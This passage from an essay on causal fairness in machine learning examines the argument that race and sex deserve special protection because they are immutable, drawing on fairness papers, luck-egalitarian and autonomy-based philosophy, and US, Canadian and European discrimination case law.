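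Fawkes and colleagues make the same point about a disability that halves the hours a person can study. Someone who reaches law school despite it is probably exceptional, and would have done exceptionally well without it. The usual model treats that person as equivalent to an average applicant without the disability.

They also derive a test for the problem. Write S = 1 for people who are in the dataset. For the usual kind of model to give the right answers about sex, a change of sex would have to multiply everybody's chance of being in the data by the same ratio. They estimate that ratio for the Adult dataset, a widely used extract from the American census, in which 33 per cent of people are women, compared with 50.9 per cent of the population:

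P(S = 1 | female) / P(S = 1 | male) = (0.33 × 0.491) / (0.67 × 0.509) = 0.475

Men were therefore about 2.1 times as likely as women to be included. But the dataset included everyone in the census records who met certain rules, such as working at least some hours and earning more than $100 a year, so a woman who met the rules was certain to be included. If she had been a man, her probability of being included would have to be 2.1, which is impossible, so no model of the usual kind can be right for these data.

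The test does not settle the law-school case, where the ratio is 0.789 and nobody has identified a group of women whose chance of applying is higher than that. Fawkes and colleagues instead argue more generally that people decide whether to apply partly based on their grades, so sex would be unrelated to hidden traits among applicants only if the influences balanced exactly. That seems right, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the error's size. A full census or a random sample of the population would avoid the problem.

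They prove that if an analyst uses the usual model anyway, its predictions will have the same distribution for each group in the data. Some people may want this form of equality for its own sake, but it is not evidence about how any applicant would have fared with a different sex.

### Everything later is post-treatment

Race and gender have few causes because they are determined early. For the same reason, almost everything else about a person is post-treatment, as Rahmattalabi and Xiang observed of gender. This complicates comparing like with like. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 34 per cent of the women. Within individual departments the rates were about equal, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Comparing men and women within departments removes the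 part of gender's effect that runs through the choice of department. This is sensible for testing whether admissions officers treated women worse, but a mistake for measuring how much being a woman reduced a person's chance of getting into Berkeley.

In the simulated hiring data, two such answers are both correct but have opposite signs. Liberals' overall advantage of 2.7 points includes the benefit of their community service, which employers reward. If community service and home address are held at the values they would have for a conservative, being liberal lowers the chance of a job by 11.7 points.

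Adjusting for a later feature can also create a false link, as happened in the law-school data. Suppose women need more talent than men to earn the same qualifications, because teachers give them less help. Then women with a given qualification will be more talented, on average, than men with the same one. If employers notice talent but hire equally qualified women and men at equal rates, they will appear even-handed even though they are passing over talented women. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2019) write in *Fairness through Causal Awareness* that a common remedy is to leave out all post-treatment variables. If the attribute is fixed at conception, that would leave almost nothing to adjust for.

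They instead use the observed features as clues to a person's hidden traits, as in the calculation of Bob's background factor from his income. Using a post-treatment variable is legitimate there because the model accounts for the attribute's influence on it. But the answer depends on the model's equations, and *Counterfactual Fairness* acknowledges that such equations are in general impossible to falsify, even with experiments on every variable.

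Another approach allows some effects of the attribute to influence the prediction. In *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a construction company that hires for strength. Gender affects strength, but they treat strength as an "admissible" basis for the decision. They require the prediction to stay the same when gender is set to a different value and the admissible features are held fixed. This recovers some of the accuracy lost by dropping every descendant of the attribute. But the causal graph does not determine which features are admissible. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) say only that a society might consider the use of department choice acceptable in the Berkeley case. Someone who thought that schools had steered girls away from the less crowded subjects could reasonably disagree.

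Unlike race and gender, a trait acquired in adulthood comes after many of the variables an analyst might adjust for. School grades, for example, come before a marriage at thirty, so adjusting for them doesn't remove any of marriage's effect on earnings. The analyst needs to adjust for them because they may influence both who marries and who earns more.

### What recent papers assume

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use the original method, though some question its assumptions. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) repeats the advice to predict from non-descendants. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) observes that many methods assume a reliable causal structure, although full causal graphs are rarely available.

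Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the argument from immutability in almost its original form in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* They reason that sex and race in tabular data usually stand for immutable genetic information, so no other attribute causes them. They drop this assumption for photographs, where "sex" means visible features such as a beard, which correlate with hair length but do not cause it. They edited pictures of celebrities to change the person's apparent sex and tested programs that judge whether the hair is blond. One training method cut the share of judgements that changed with the edit from 10.3 to 2.5 per cent. But the largest gap between the sexes in how the program classified people with the same hair colour rose from 47 to 51 percentage points, which is possible because a program that does not use the beard can still use hair length.

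Valério and colleagues treat race, sex and age as roots but test how much this assumption affects their results. In the Adult data, they first let an algorithm search for graphs without constraints, and their audit of three income-predicting models pointed to no discrimination against women, with high uncertainty. They then required age, native country, race and sex to come before every other variable, including marital status, and the audit found discrimination against women with high confidence. The data gave little support for this change, since a measure of disagreement among the candidate graphs rose from 0.50 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. Valério and colleagues attribute the rise to the removal of arrows that had high confidence but were unrealistic. That is plausible for an arrow from occupation to sex, but they also ruled out any arrow between native country and race, and it is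 much harder to believe that such an arrow would be unrealistic.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, draw an arrow of just this kind, from birthplace to race, on the ground that segregation has tied the two together. They study COMPAS, a tool that gives American courts a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, and they allow for hidden common causes as well. In place of a single figure, their method yields a range of effects that the data permit. They define the "spurious" part of a racial gap as the difference that would remain between two groups if everyone in both had the same race:

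P(Y_{a₀} = y | A = a₁) − P(Y_{a₀} = y | A = a₀)

Race cannot produce this difference, because the calculation sets it to a₀ for everyone. They find a positive spurious effect on the scores of African-American defendants. Valério and colleagues also analyse COMPAS records, but race is a root in their model, so any link between race and a defendant's prior convictions must be an effect of race. In the graph with birthplace, part of that link can come from where the defendant was born. "Spurious" is a technical term here, and a higher score that results from segregation may be just as unfair even though the effect is called spurious.

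## Why lack of choice might make unequal treatment unfair

A causal graph can show how race affects a decision, but not whether the effect is unfair. The argument from immutability therefore needs a moral premise, that it is presumptively unfair to disadvantage people for traits they did not choose. Philosophers have defended this premise by appealing to responsibility, arbitrariness and freedom. They disagree about which traits it covers, and about whether it matters more how a person came to have a trait or whether she can get rid of it.

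### Disadvantage without responsibility

Luck egalitarians think it unfair for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (1989) writes that the purpose of equality is to eliminate "involuntary disadvantage", meaning disadvantage that does not appropriately reflect choices the person has made, is making or would make. He borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck, which comes from a risk the person could have declined, and brute luck, which does not. Someone who loses money at a casino has bad option luck, while someone born blind has bad brute luck.

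For race and gender, the argument runs:

1. It is unfair for one person to be worse off than another unless the difference reflects some choice or fault of theirs.
2. Nobody chooses their race or sex, or is at fault for it.
3. If a decision-maker disadvantages a woman because of her race or sex, the difference between her and other people therefore reflects no choice or fault.
4. Her disadvantage is unfair.

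Cohen allows other values to limit the pursuit of equality. For example, a person could accept that having rich parents is brute luck and still think that removing every effect of that luck would do too much damage to family life. In a later passage, which Mises Daily quotes, Cohen adds desert to choice and fault as things that can make an inequality fair. He writes that any other inequality is unfair and that nothing can remove that injustice. A decision can therefore be right overall and still leave an unfairness that someone ought to make up for.

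When someone is at a disadvantage, Cohen asks whether she could have avoided it and whether she could now overcome it. These questions match the two senses in which a personal trait can be immutable. In Cohen's view, if she could have avoided the disadvantage, she has no claim on grounds of equality. If she couldn't have avoided it but could now overcome it, society should subsidise her effort to do so. Society owes her compensation for the disadvantage itself only if that would be cheaper than the subsidy, or if she cannot overcome it.

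This test covers many more traits than those listed in law. Cohen borrows Dworkin's example of Louis, who needs ancient claret and plovers' eggs to be as content as other people. Louis deliberately cultivated these tastes, so Cohen would not pay for them. In another example, Paul loves photography but can't afford it, while Fred can easily afford to fish. Paul could fish too, but he hates it and could not have helped hating it. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography because he objects to any disadvantage beyond a person's control, whether it comes from their body, finances or tastes.

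Religion looks like a harder case because an adult convert chose her faith and someone raised in a faith can leave it, so neither might seem to have a complaint against an employer who rejects them for it. But the convert did not choose the employer's hostility to her faith, and Cohen's word "appropriately" leaves room to say that the lost job does not reflect her choice in the right way. This reply protects religion but makes the origin of a trait much less important, since the convert and the Black applicant can now make the same complaint, that they did not choose how the employer would respond.

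### From unequal lives to unfair decisions

Cohen writes about how a whole society shares out advantages, whereas a fairness analyst usually has to judge particular decisions. Segall (2012) connects the two in *What's so Bad about Discrimination?*, arguing that discrimination is bad when, and because, it undermines equality of opportunity. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Segall later refined this view in the book *Why Inequality Matters*, arguing that unequal well-being is always bad unless it results from choices people made from equal sets of opportunities, but that equal well-being is never bad. On this view, equality itself gives no reason to make reckless people bear the consequences of their choices.

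Segall considers an example from the legal philosopher Sophia Moreau, in which equal numbers of a town's restaurants turn away Jews, Muslims and other groups, so everyone has the same number of places to eat. Segall denies that this is discrimination. In *Discrimination and Equality of Opportunity*, Knight (2017) finds that denial implausible. Knight seems right, since it is hard to see how a Muslim's rejection at one restaurant could invalidate a Jewish customer's complaint about another.

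Knight's main objection is that a decision can promote equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Suppose a planning officer refuses permission for a Hindu temple that would benefit local Hindus and harm no one. If the Hindus already have better opportunities than their neighbours, the refusal makes opportunities more equal. Segall then has no ground for objecting to it, even if the officer was discriminating against Hindus. Segall has answered this kind of objection by saying that an inequality always calls for a justification. Knight replies that this inequality is easy to justify, because the temple would help some people without harming anyone.

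Knight therefore proposes two rules in order of priority. The first is to do the most good, counting a benefit for more when it goes to someone who is badly off or deserving. The second is to hold a fair contest wherever the first rule permits, which means judging candidates only on characteristics relevant to how they would do the job. If two applicants are equally qualified, well off and deserving, and one loses out because of her religion, the first rule gives no reason to choose either over the other, since one of them had to miss out. But the employer has broken the second rule by not giving equally qualified people an equal chance. In *The Injustice of Discrimination*, Knight also favours combining the disadvantage that victims suffer relative to others with the disadvantage they suffer in absolute terms.

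Neither of Knight's two rules depends on whether the applicant chose her religion. Luck egalitarianism gives a reason to care about gaps between groups that remain after many decisions, but it is a much weaker explanation of what is wrong with any one decision.

### Measuring effort by rank

Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, suggested basing fair prediction methods on Dworkin's theory, which they summarise as letting benefits vary with people's ambitions but not with their unchosen circumstances. They warned that this would require a lot of information and might be hard to express mathematically. The economist John Roemer had already formalised a related idea mathematically, most fully in *Equality of Opportunity* (1998).

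Roemer divides the causes of a person's success into circumstances, for which society does not hold her responsible, and effort, for which it does. Circumstances might include race, sex and the parents' education. People with the same circumstances form a type. Within each type, the analyst ranks people by effort, from 0 for the least to 1 for the most. Write v_t(π) for the outcome, such as income or an exam score, of a person in type t whose rank is π. Opportunities are equal if, for any two types s and t and every rank π:

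v_s(π) = v_t(π)

People at different ranks may have different outcomes, because their effort differed. People at the same rank in different types may not.

In an invented example, type A students have parents with degrees and type B students do not. Each hour of weekly study adds 2 points to an exam score. With no study, a type A student would score 40, thanks to better schools and help at home, and a type B student would score 30.

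| Rank within type | Type A: hours | Type A: score | Type B: hours | Type B: score | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 10 | 60 | 4 | 38 | 22 |
| Median | 15 | 70 | 8 | 46 | 24 |
| 80th percentile | 20 | 80 | 12 | 54 | 26 |

At the median, type B students study 7 hours less than type A students, but this may be because they have evening jobs, share a bedroom, or know nobody who has gone to university. None of them chose to belong to a group in which 8 hours is typical. An analyst who compared students with equal hours of study would find a gap of only 10 points, and would blame type B students for the other 14 points of the gap at the median. Because effort is partly a result of circumstances, Roemer removes that part by comparing students by their rank within their type. A type B student who studies for 12 hours studies less than the median type A student, but more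 than four-fifths of the people who grew up in circumstances like hers.

Roemer's best-known example compares steelworkers and professors who smoke. Steelworkers tend to smoke for more years. He holds that a steelworker who has smoked for the median number of years among steelworkers is no more to blame than a professor who has smoked for the median number among professors, even though the steelworker has smoked much longer.

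Full equality is rarely possible, so Roemer also gives a rule for ranking policies. At each rank, take the outcome of whichever type does worst there, then choose the policy φ that makes the average of these outcomes as high as possible:

maximise ∫ min_t v_t(π, φ) dπ

Suppose the school can afford tutoring that adds 6 points to every score, or tutoring that adds 12 points to type B scores alone. Type B does worse at every rank under both plans. Its average over the three ranks in the table would be 52 under the first plan and 58 under the second, so the second is better by Roemer's rule. The second plan would also shrink the gaps to 10, 12 and 14 points. The rule also avoids the problem with the Hindu temple, since a school would get no credit for holding back the children of graduates.

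The results depend heavily on which factors count as circumstances. Consider a boy of type B who studies for 4 hours a week because he looks after a sick parent. He ranks near the bottom of all type B students but might be at the median of those who care for a relative. He therefore looks lazy or typical depending on whether the analyst counts caring as a circumstance. Roemer leaves it to each society to decide what goes on the list. Race and sex qualify easily because nobody is responsible for them, but the same is true of parental income and, for many luck egalitarians, of innate talent. The model provides a way to treat race and sex as sensitive attributes, but it gives them no priority over these other factors.

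Roemer did not intend this approach for every decision. A hospital that hired surgeons by how they ranked among people from similar circumstances would sometimes reject the better surgeon in favour of one who had tried harder in worse conditions. Roemer distinguishes levelling the field before a competition from non-discrimination, which requires selectors to consider only attributes relevant to the position.

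### Unchosen traits as arbitrary grounds

A simpler defence of the moral premise starts from the decision itself:

1. A decision-maker should not disadvantage anyone on an arbitrary ground.
2. A trait for which a person is not responsible, or which she cannot give up, is an arbitrary ground for any decision.
3. Race and sex are traits of this kind.
4. A decision-maker should therefore not disadvantage anyone because of race or sex.

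If race is an arbitrary basis for any decision because nobody chose it, no business goal can make using it acceptable. A narrower definition would call a trait arbitrary only if it is irrelevant to the decision-maker's goal. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a restaurant owner who would lose racist customers by hiring staff of a certain race. Race is relevant to this owner's profits, and refusing to hire such staff still seems discriminatory.

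The difficulty is that "arbitrary" can mean either undeserved or irrelevant to the decision. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected to letting people's shares of income and wealth depend on factors that are arbitrary from a moral point of view. Someone who attends an expensive private school did nothing to deserve that advantage, and Rawls thought natural talent was no better a basis for settling who gets what. But he did not conclude that orchestras should ignore musical ability. A violinist's talent is an excellent reason to hire her, even though she does not deserve it. Rawls wanted people with similar talent and motivation to have similar prospects, and he would allow unequal rewards only where they also help the worst off.

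The first premise is plausible if "arbitrary" means irrelevant to the decision, but the second is plausible only if it means undeserved. No single meaning makes both premises convincing, so the argument does not work as it stands.

Knight thinks that an employer who cannot separate two candidates may flip a coin, even though the result has nothing to do with what either of them chose or deserves. Segall has insisted that employers hire only for relevant reasons, which might rule out the coin, but Knight sees no fairer method when the relevant reasons don't settle the choice. If employers may decide by coin toss but not by religion, arbitrariness can't fully explain why deciding by religion is unfair. One difference is that the coin gives both candidates an equal chance. Another is that a candidate who loses one toss may win the next, whereas a candidate rejected because of her race can expect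 to be rejected again by the next employer who thinks the same way.

### Freedom from the cost of a trait

The legal philosopher John Gardner made this kind of control over one's own life the basis of his account in *On the Ground of Her Sex(uality)* (1998). His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. To lead an autonomous life, people must be able to shape it by choosing among enough valuable options.
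2. Those who treat a woman worse because of a status she cannot change limit her options by their own choices, and nothing that she chooses can make a difference.
3. Those who treat her worse because of a fundamental choice, such as her religion, make one valuable option more costly than others.
4. Both kinds of treatment can wrong her, because both reduce her autonomy.

Gardner defines a fundamental choice as a choice between valuable options that should be open to people whatever else they choose. He therefore protects race and religion for the same reason, and immutability is only one way for a trait to qualify. He also has a different kind of immutability in mind from the one that matters most to luck egalitarians. A woman blinded by her own recklessness can do no more about an employer who refuses blind applicants than a woman born blind can. Under Gardner's reasoning, both women have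 the same complaint, whereas Cohen's first question counts against the reckless woman, at least when she seeks compensation for her blindness.

Tarunabh Khaitan argues in *A Theory of Discrimination Law* (2015) that a ground deserves legal protection if it meets two conditions. It must divide people into groups with a substantial and lasting gap in advantage between them, and it must be either immutable or a valuable fundamental choice. Star signs are immutable but fail the first condition, because Scorpios are not a disadvantaged group. Smoking might meet the first condition in a country where smokers are much poorer than other people, but few would call it a valuable choice.

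In Khaitan's theory, people are fully free only when they can pursue objectively valuable activities. Moreau (2018), in *Discrimination and Freedom*, objects that judges would then have to ask whether a trait was really valuable, and so pass judgement on groups that ought to speak for themselves. If Khaitan replied that courts need not ask this, the law would fit his theory badly. Moreau would prefer a version in which people decide for themselves what matters in their lives.

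In her 2010 article *What is Discrimination?*, Moreau argued that people have a right to make certain decisions without being burdened by "normatively extraneous features", such as skin colour or gender. She later defined this "deliberative freedom" as the freedom to decide how to live without having to treat certain traits, or other people's assumptions about them, as burdens. For example, an African-Canadian woman who is late for a job interview has to expect the employer to think she is lazy, while another applicant could expect him to blame the bus. When she collects her light-skinned children from school, the teachers may take her for their nanny. She has to plan around such assumptions all the time, even when nobody denies her anything.

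Moreau uses two further examples to show that victims care about freedom for its own sake. In the first, a shop puts all its female recruits on the tills and all its male recruits in the stockroom. The jobs have equal standing, so the policy demeans neither group, but it limits the freedom of both. In the second, promotion makes women and members of ethnic minorities more stressed and less happy. Few people would think this weakens their claim to an equal chance of promotion. This is a problem for any luck egalitarian who measures opportunity purely by the well-being it leads to.

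Almost any rule limits someone's freedom, so whether a limit is unfair depends on which burdens people have a right to avoid. *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination* argues against Moreau that many restrictions on deliberative freedom are not wrong in any respect. For example, a man with a poor singing voice has to treat it as a drawback when he considers a career in opera, but nobody wrongs him. Moreau agrees that people are entitled to deliberative freedom only in some circumstances, which she identifies by weighing the interests of everyone involved. A blind passenger with a guide dog may be entitled to a ride from most taxi drivers, but perhaps not from one whose religion would require him to clean all the animal hair from his car several times a day.

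Moreau also uses the legal list of protected characteristics as evidence about which traits people should not be disadvantaged by, which makes it hard to use her account to justify the list. She gives separate reasons for including race and religion. Religion is very important to people, while a person can do nothing to alter her race and so should not suffer a penalty for it. Moreau accepts that no single explanation covers both. She thinks people have the same entitlement in both cases, but for race it rests on the very premise about immutability that needed a defence. Gardner does better because he explains why it matters that a person cannot change her race.

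Another of Segall's doubts concerns people who never learn that they have lost an opportunity. Someone whose application is thrown away because of her surname may deliberate exactly as she would have otherwise. Moreau answers that losing the opportunity reduces her freedom whether or not she knows about it, but Segall is not persuaded. The answer is more convincing if freedom includes having options as well as deliberating about them, as it does in Moreau's later definition.

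Wachter is concerned with software that sorts people into groups such as dog owners or video gamers. Owning a dog is a choice, but an applicant who doesn't know that a lender's model counts it against her cannot respond, so the trait might as well be unchangeable. Wachter calls this "artificial immutability", and contrasts such models with clear criteria such as the grades needed for university, which school pupils can work towards. If she is right, people can lack control over a decision because of how the decision-maker uses a trait, even when they fully control the trait.

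### Talent, blindness and age

The main objection to all these defences is that decision-makers often use unchosen traits without wronging anyone. The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely, in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), complained that nobody had explained why courts should be suspicious of laws that classify people by immutable characteristics. Legislators are as capable as anyone of sympathy for people who cannot help their condition. And those who appeal to immutability generally accept laws that classify people by intelligence or physical disability. The philosopher Bernard Boxill argued similarly in *Blacks and Social Justice* (1984) that it is no injustice to refuse a driving licence to a blind person, or a place on a basketball team to someone with little athletic ability. (Boxill also doubted that immutability was necessary, since discrimination by skin colour would still be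 unjust if a drug could change it.)

Luck egalitarians can answer by judging a decision separately from the inequality that results. A blind man should not have a driving licence, but society may owe him cheap transport. Cohen would give a wheelchair to a man who cannot walk even if he were happy without one, like Tiny Tim in *A Christmas Carol*. An orchestra should hire the most talented violinist, but it does not follow that talented people should be richer than everyone else. As for age, a rule that stops twelve-year-olds from voting treats everybody alike over a lifetime, because every adult was once twelve.

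These answers work well for blindness and talent. The answer about age is too broad. It would also justify forcing everyone to retire at fifty, since that rule would treat people alike over a whole life, yet many would still find it unfair. The answer about talent also creates a problem, because if the untalented suffer an unfair disadvantage in just the way that victims of racism do, then lack of choice gives an analyst no more reason to examine lending by race than by talent.

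Another reply is that the presumption of unfairness no longer holds when a trait is relevant, as eyesight is to driving but race is not to repaying a loan. Ely anticipated this reply and thought it left immutability with little role, because relevance would then determine which treatment is unfair. His claim can be tested by comparing equally irrelevant traits. It is wrong for an office manager to reject applicants for dyed hair, but it seems worse to reject them for facial birthmarks, and the obvious difference is that applicants can remove hair dye. So Ely goes a little too far. Yet rejecting applicants for their religion seems at least as bad as rejecting them for a birthmark, even though people can in principle give up their faith.

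The appeal to relevance also permits too much. The restaurant owner with racist customers could use it, and so could a lender in a town where employers discriminate against one racial group. Members of that group would lose their jobs more often and miss more payments, so race would help to predict default. To rule these cases out, a defender of the presumption must say that relevance does not count when it results from other people's prejudice. That restriction is sensible, but it would be just as sensible for religion, so the immutability of race cannot be what justifies it.

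Peter Vallentyne's definition of "invidious discrimination", which Knight quotes, has two conditions. The victim must not be responsible for having the trait, and the treatment must rest on hatred, a mistaken belief that the group is morally inferior, or a seriously mistaken factual belief about it. In Boxill's case, an examiner who refuses a licence to a blind driver does not discriminate invidiously, because the examiner makes no such mistake. But if an adult convert to Catholicism is responsible for her conversion, an employer who rejects her out of hatred for Catholics does not discriminate invidiously either, because the first condition is not met even though the second is.

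A more modest reply is that a person's inability to change a trait makes a decision based on it more serious, but does not in itself make the decision unfair. Suppose an employer requires a driving licence for an office job. A sighted applicant who has never learned to drive can take lessons, but a blind applicant can never meet the requirement. The employer therefore needs a better reason for the rule than convenience, and should check whether the job involves driving. This explains why it is acceptable to refuse a blind person a driving licence for a reason as strong as road safety, and why the same person has a complaint when the reason is weak.

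How much unequal treatment harms someone, however, depends on how often they meet it. If one eccentric employer rejects a woman for being a Scorpio, she can't change her date of birth, but she can apply elsewhere. If most employers, landlords and banks rejected Scorpios, she would struggle to find a job, a home or a loan, although her star sign would be no more immutable than before.

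## How courts have used and stretched immutability

Judges have long used lack of choice to explain why the law restricts unequal treatment on some grounds and not others. They have also had to apply the idea to things people can change, such as hairstyles, languages and citizenship. Some courts protected only what a person cannot change, while others also protected traits a person could give up but should not have to.

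### Responsibility and the accident of birth

*Weber v. Aetna* (1972) concerned a Louisiana man who died of workplace injuries. He left four children by his wife and two by the woman he was living with. Under the state's compensation law, the four children born within marriage came first, and their claims exhausted the benefits, so the other two got nothing. Their father could not have prevented this by acknowledging them, because Louisiana did not let a man acknowledge children whose mother he was not free to marry.

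The US Supreme Court struck down the rule. Louisiana wanted to discourage relationships outside marriage, but Justice Lewis Powell doubted that anyone would avoid such a relationship because a child might one day be denied compensation. He also objected that the state was punishing children for what their parents had done, when legal burdens should bear some relation to individual responsibility or wrongdoing and no child is responsible for its own birth.

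A year later, *Frontiero v. Richardson* applied this reasoning to sex. Sharron Frontiero, an Air Force lieutenant, asked for housing and medical benefits for her husband. A serviceman received them for his wife automatically, but a servicewoman had to prove that her husband relied on her for more than half of his support. Frontiero's husband was a student whose veterans' benefits covered more than half of his costs, so he did not qualify. Eight of the nine justices held the rule unconstitutional. Justice William Brennan, writing for himself and three others, called sex "an immutable characteristic determined solely by the accident of birth", as race and national origin are, and quoted the passage on responsibility from *Weber*.

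The principle fits *Frontiero* less well. Louisiana was penalising people for conduct that wasn't theirs. The Air Force was saving paperwork, without blaming women for anything, by assuming that wives usually depend on their husbands and that husbands seldom depend on their wives. Brennan's opinion is the best-known judicial statement of the argument from immutability, but lack of choice was only one of the reasons he gave. He recognised that intelligence and physical disability are also unchosen, and wrote that sex differs from them because it often has no bearing on a person's ability. He also relied on the long history of discrimination against women and on how visible a person's sex is.

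Brennan's opinion was one vote short of a majority, and the Court never adopted his view that sex should be treated exactly like race. Under current US constitutional law, a government that classifies people by race must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny. Classifications by sex get intermediate scrutiny and must be substantially related to an important objective. Most other laws need only a rational basis, and almost all of them pass.

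### Hair and language at work

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on employment discrimination, forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It does not mention immutability, but federal appeals courts used the idea to narrow what the statute covers.

In *Willingham v. Macon Telegraph* (1975), a Georgia newspaper had refused to hire a man with long hair, although it employed women with long hair. The Fifth Circuit ruled for the newspaper. It reasoned that Title VII exists to open jobs to people, and that a rule about hair length doesn't close jobs to men because any man can get a haircut. An applicant who disliked the rule could comply or look for work elsewhere. The court still protected some choices by making an exception for fundamental rights, such as marrying and having children.

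*Garcia v. Gloor* (1980) extended the reasoning to language. A lumber company in Texas allowed its staff to speak Spanish with Spanish-speaking customers but not with one another. Hector Garcia, a Mexican-American salesman, lost his job after answering a colleague's question in Spanish. The court thought language might be as immutable as skin colour for someone who spoke only Spanish. But Garcia was bilingual, and the judges held that a bilingual person chooses which language to use, so he had less protection because he had learned English.

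The Eleventh Circuit, which inherited these precedents when Congress split the Fifth Circuit, followed them in *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions* (2016). A company in Alabama offered Chastity Jones, a Black woman, a job in a call centre, then withdrew the offer when she refused to cut off her dreadlocks. The EEOC, which enforces Title VII, argued that dreadlocks suit the texture of Black people's hair and are closely associated with Black people. The court replied that hair texture is immutable but hairstyle is a choice, though it conceded that the line between them can be a fine one.

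When the full court declined to rehear the case, Judge Beverly Martin dissented, citing *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). Ann Hopkins's firm had refused to make her a partner, partly because colleagues wanted her to walk, talk and dress in a more feminine way. She could have changed all three, yet the Supreme Court treated the demand as evidence of sex discrimination.

Martin's objection is strong. Title VII requires a court to decide whether an employer acted because of race or sex, and an employer can do that by acting on a trait the applicant could change. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court tested for this by asking whether the employer would have decided differently if only the employee's sex had been different. By that test, sex was a cause of Willingham's rejection, since a woman with the same hair could have had the job, although the Court did not decide whether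 dress codes are lawful. Jones's case is harder because her employer claimed to apply the same rule to everyone. Title VII has a separate procedure for neutral rules that burden one group more, in which the employer can defend the rule as a business necessity, but the agency had not used it.

A fairness analyst who applied these courts' reasoning to a causal graph would ignore any effect of race that passes through a feature the applicant could change. The analyst would then overlook a lender that marked applicants down for their accents or for first names common among Black Americans, on the ground that people can change both. The immutability of race would become a reason not to examine many of the ways race affects decisions.

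*Against Immutability* (Clarke, 2015) observes that this narrow idea remained influential in employment cases even as it mattered less in the Supreme Court's constitutional cases. Courts have used it to limit what counts as discrimination based on race, sex or disability.

### Traits no one should have to change

A wider test came from refugee law. *In re Acosta* (1985) concerned Acosta, a taxi driver from El Salvador. Guerrillas had threatened members of his drivers' cooperative for refusing to join work stoppages. US law protects people who face persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in "a particular social group". The Board of Immigration Appeals interpreted the last phrase by reasoning that a social group should resemble the other four grounds. It held that each of those is something a person either cannot change or should not be required to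 change because it is fundamental to identity or conscience. Acosta lost under this test because he could have changed jobs or joined the stoppages.

In *Watkins v. U.S. Army*, decided in the late 1980s, Perry Watkins challenged the Army's refusal to let him re-enlist. The Army had refused because he was gay. Most of the judges who ruled for him did so because the Army had already re-enlisted him several times knowing this. Judge William Norris, in a concurring opinion, instead argued that the Constitution requires strict scrutiny of laws aimed at gay people. He noted that courts already protected foreigners, even though they can become citizens, and he made the same point as Boxill about a treatment that could change skin colour. He concluded that a trait could count as immutable if it was "so central to a person's identity" that penalising someone for keeping it would be abhorrent, however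 easy it was to change.

Clarke traces how this test spread through gay rights litigation. The supreme courts of California, Connecticut, Iowa and New Mexico adopted versions of it, as did many federal courts. In 2014, a federal judge in Wisconsin held that it was enough for sexual orientation to be fundamental to a person's identity, whether or not it was immutable. The US Supreme Court called sexual orientation immutable in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, its 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, but Clarke points out that the Court did not explain what it meant by the word or whether immutability affected the result.

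Canada's Supreme Court explained the wider test most fully in *Corbiere v. Canada* (1999), which concerned a federal statute that let members of a First Nations band vote in its elections only if they ordinarily lived on the reserve. Canada's Charter of Rights names several forbidden grounds of discrimination and allows courts to add "analogous" ones, as the court had done with marital status in *Miron v. Trudel*. Justices Beverley McLachlin and Michel Bastarache, writing for the majority, reasoned that the named grounds are either actually immutable, like race, or constructively immutable, like religion, which people can change only with unacceptable harm to their identity. They also described such traits as ones the state has no legitimate interest in expecting people to change to receive equal treatment.

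The court held that the status of an Indigenous band member living off the reserve was an analogous ground. Members living off the reserve had often left because it lacked housing or work, and some had never been free to live there. Moving back could be impossible or very difficult, and losing the vote cut them off from a community that was part of who they were. Where someone lives is not usually a trait of this kind, and the majority stressed that it was not protecting the ordinary decisions Canadians make about where to live.

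The Canadian approach handles religion much better than the narrow test does. But a constructively immutable trait can still change in response to a policy. For example, some members would move back to a reserve if a government paid for new houses there. An analyst therefore has to be as careful about dates as with marital status.

### Choice as a reason against the claimant

A court that considers a discrimination claim stronger when the claimant did not choose the trait may infer that the claim is weaker when the claimant had a choice. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of the rights it protects, and the European Court of Human Rights usually requires "very weighty reasons" for unequal treatment based on nationality. Two cases against Latvia tested this approach.

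When Latvia regained its independence from the Soviet Union, many people who had moved there in Soviet times became "permanently resident non-citizens", who could stay but were not nationals of any country. Latvia counted work done elsewhere in the Soviet Union toward the pensions of citizens, but generally not of non-citizens. In *Andrejeva v. Latvia* (2009), a non-citizen who had worked in Latvia for a Soviet employer based outside it challenged this difference and won. The government argued that she could have become a citizen. The court answered that it had to take her situation as it stood, because a ban on discrimination would have no substance if states could defeat claims by saying that the victim could have changed the trait.

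The European Court of Human Rights reached the opposite result in *Savickis and Others v. Latvia* (2022), by ten votes to seven. The applicants had worked outside Latvia before they had any link with it. The court gave weight to their "personal choice" to remain non-citizens when citizenship was open to them. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2022), the judges noted that the file contained no evidence that any applicant had tried to obtain Latvian citizenship. They relied on *Bah v. United Kingdom* (2011), in which the court had accepted weaker reasons for unequal treatment based on immigration status because that status involves some choice. But in *Bah* the court had contrasted immigration status with nationality, for which it still required weightier reasons.

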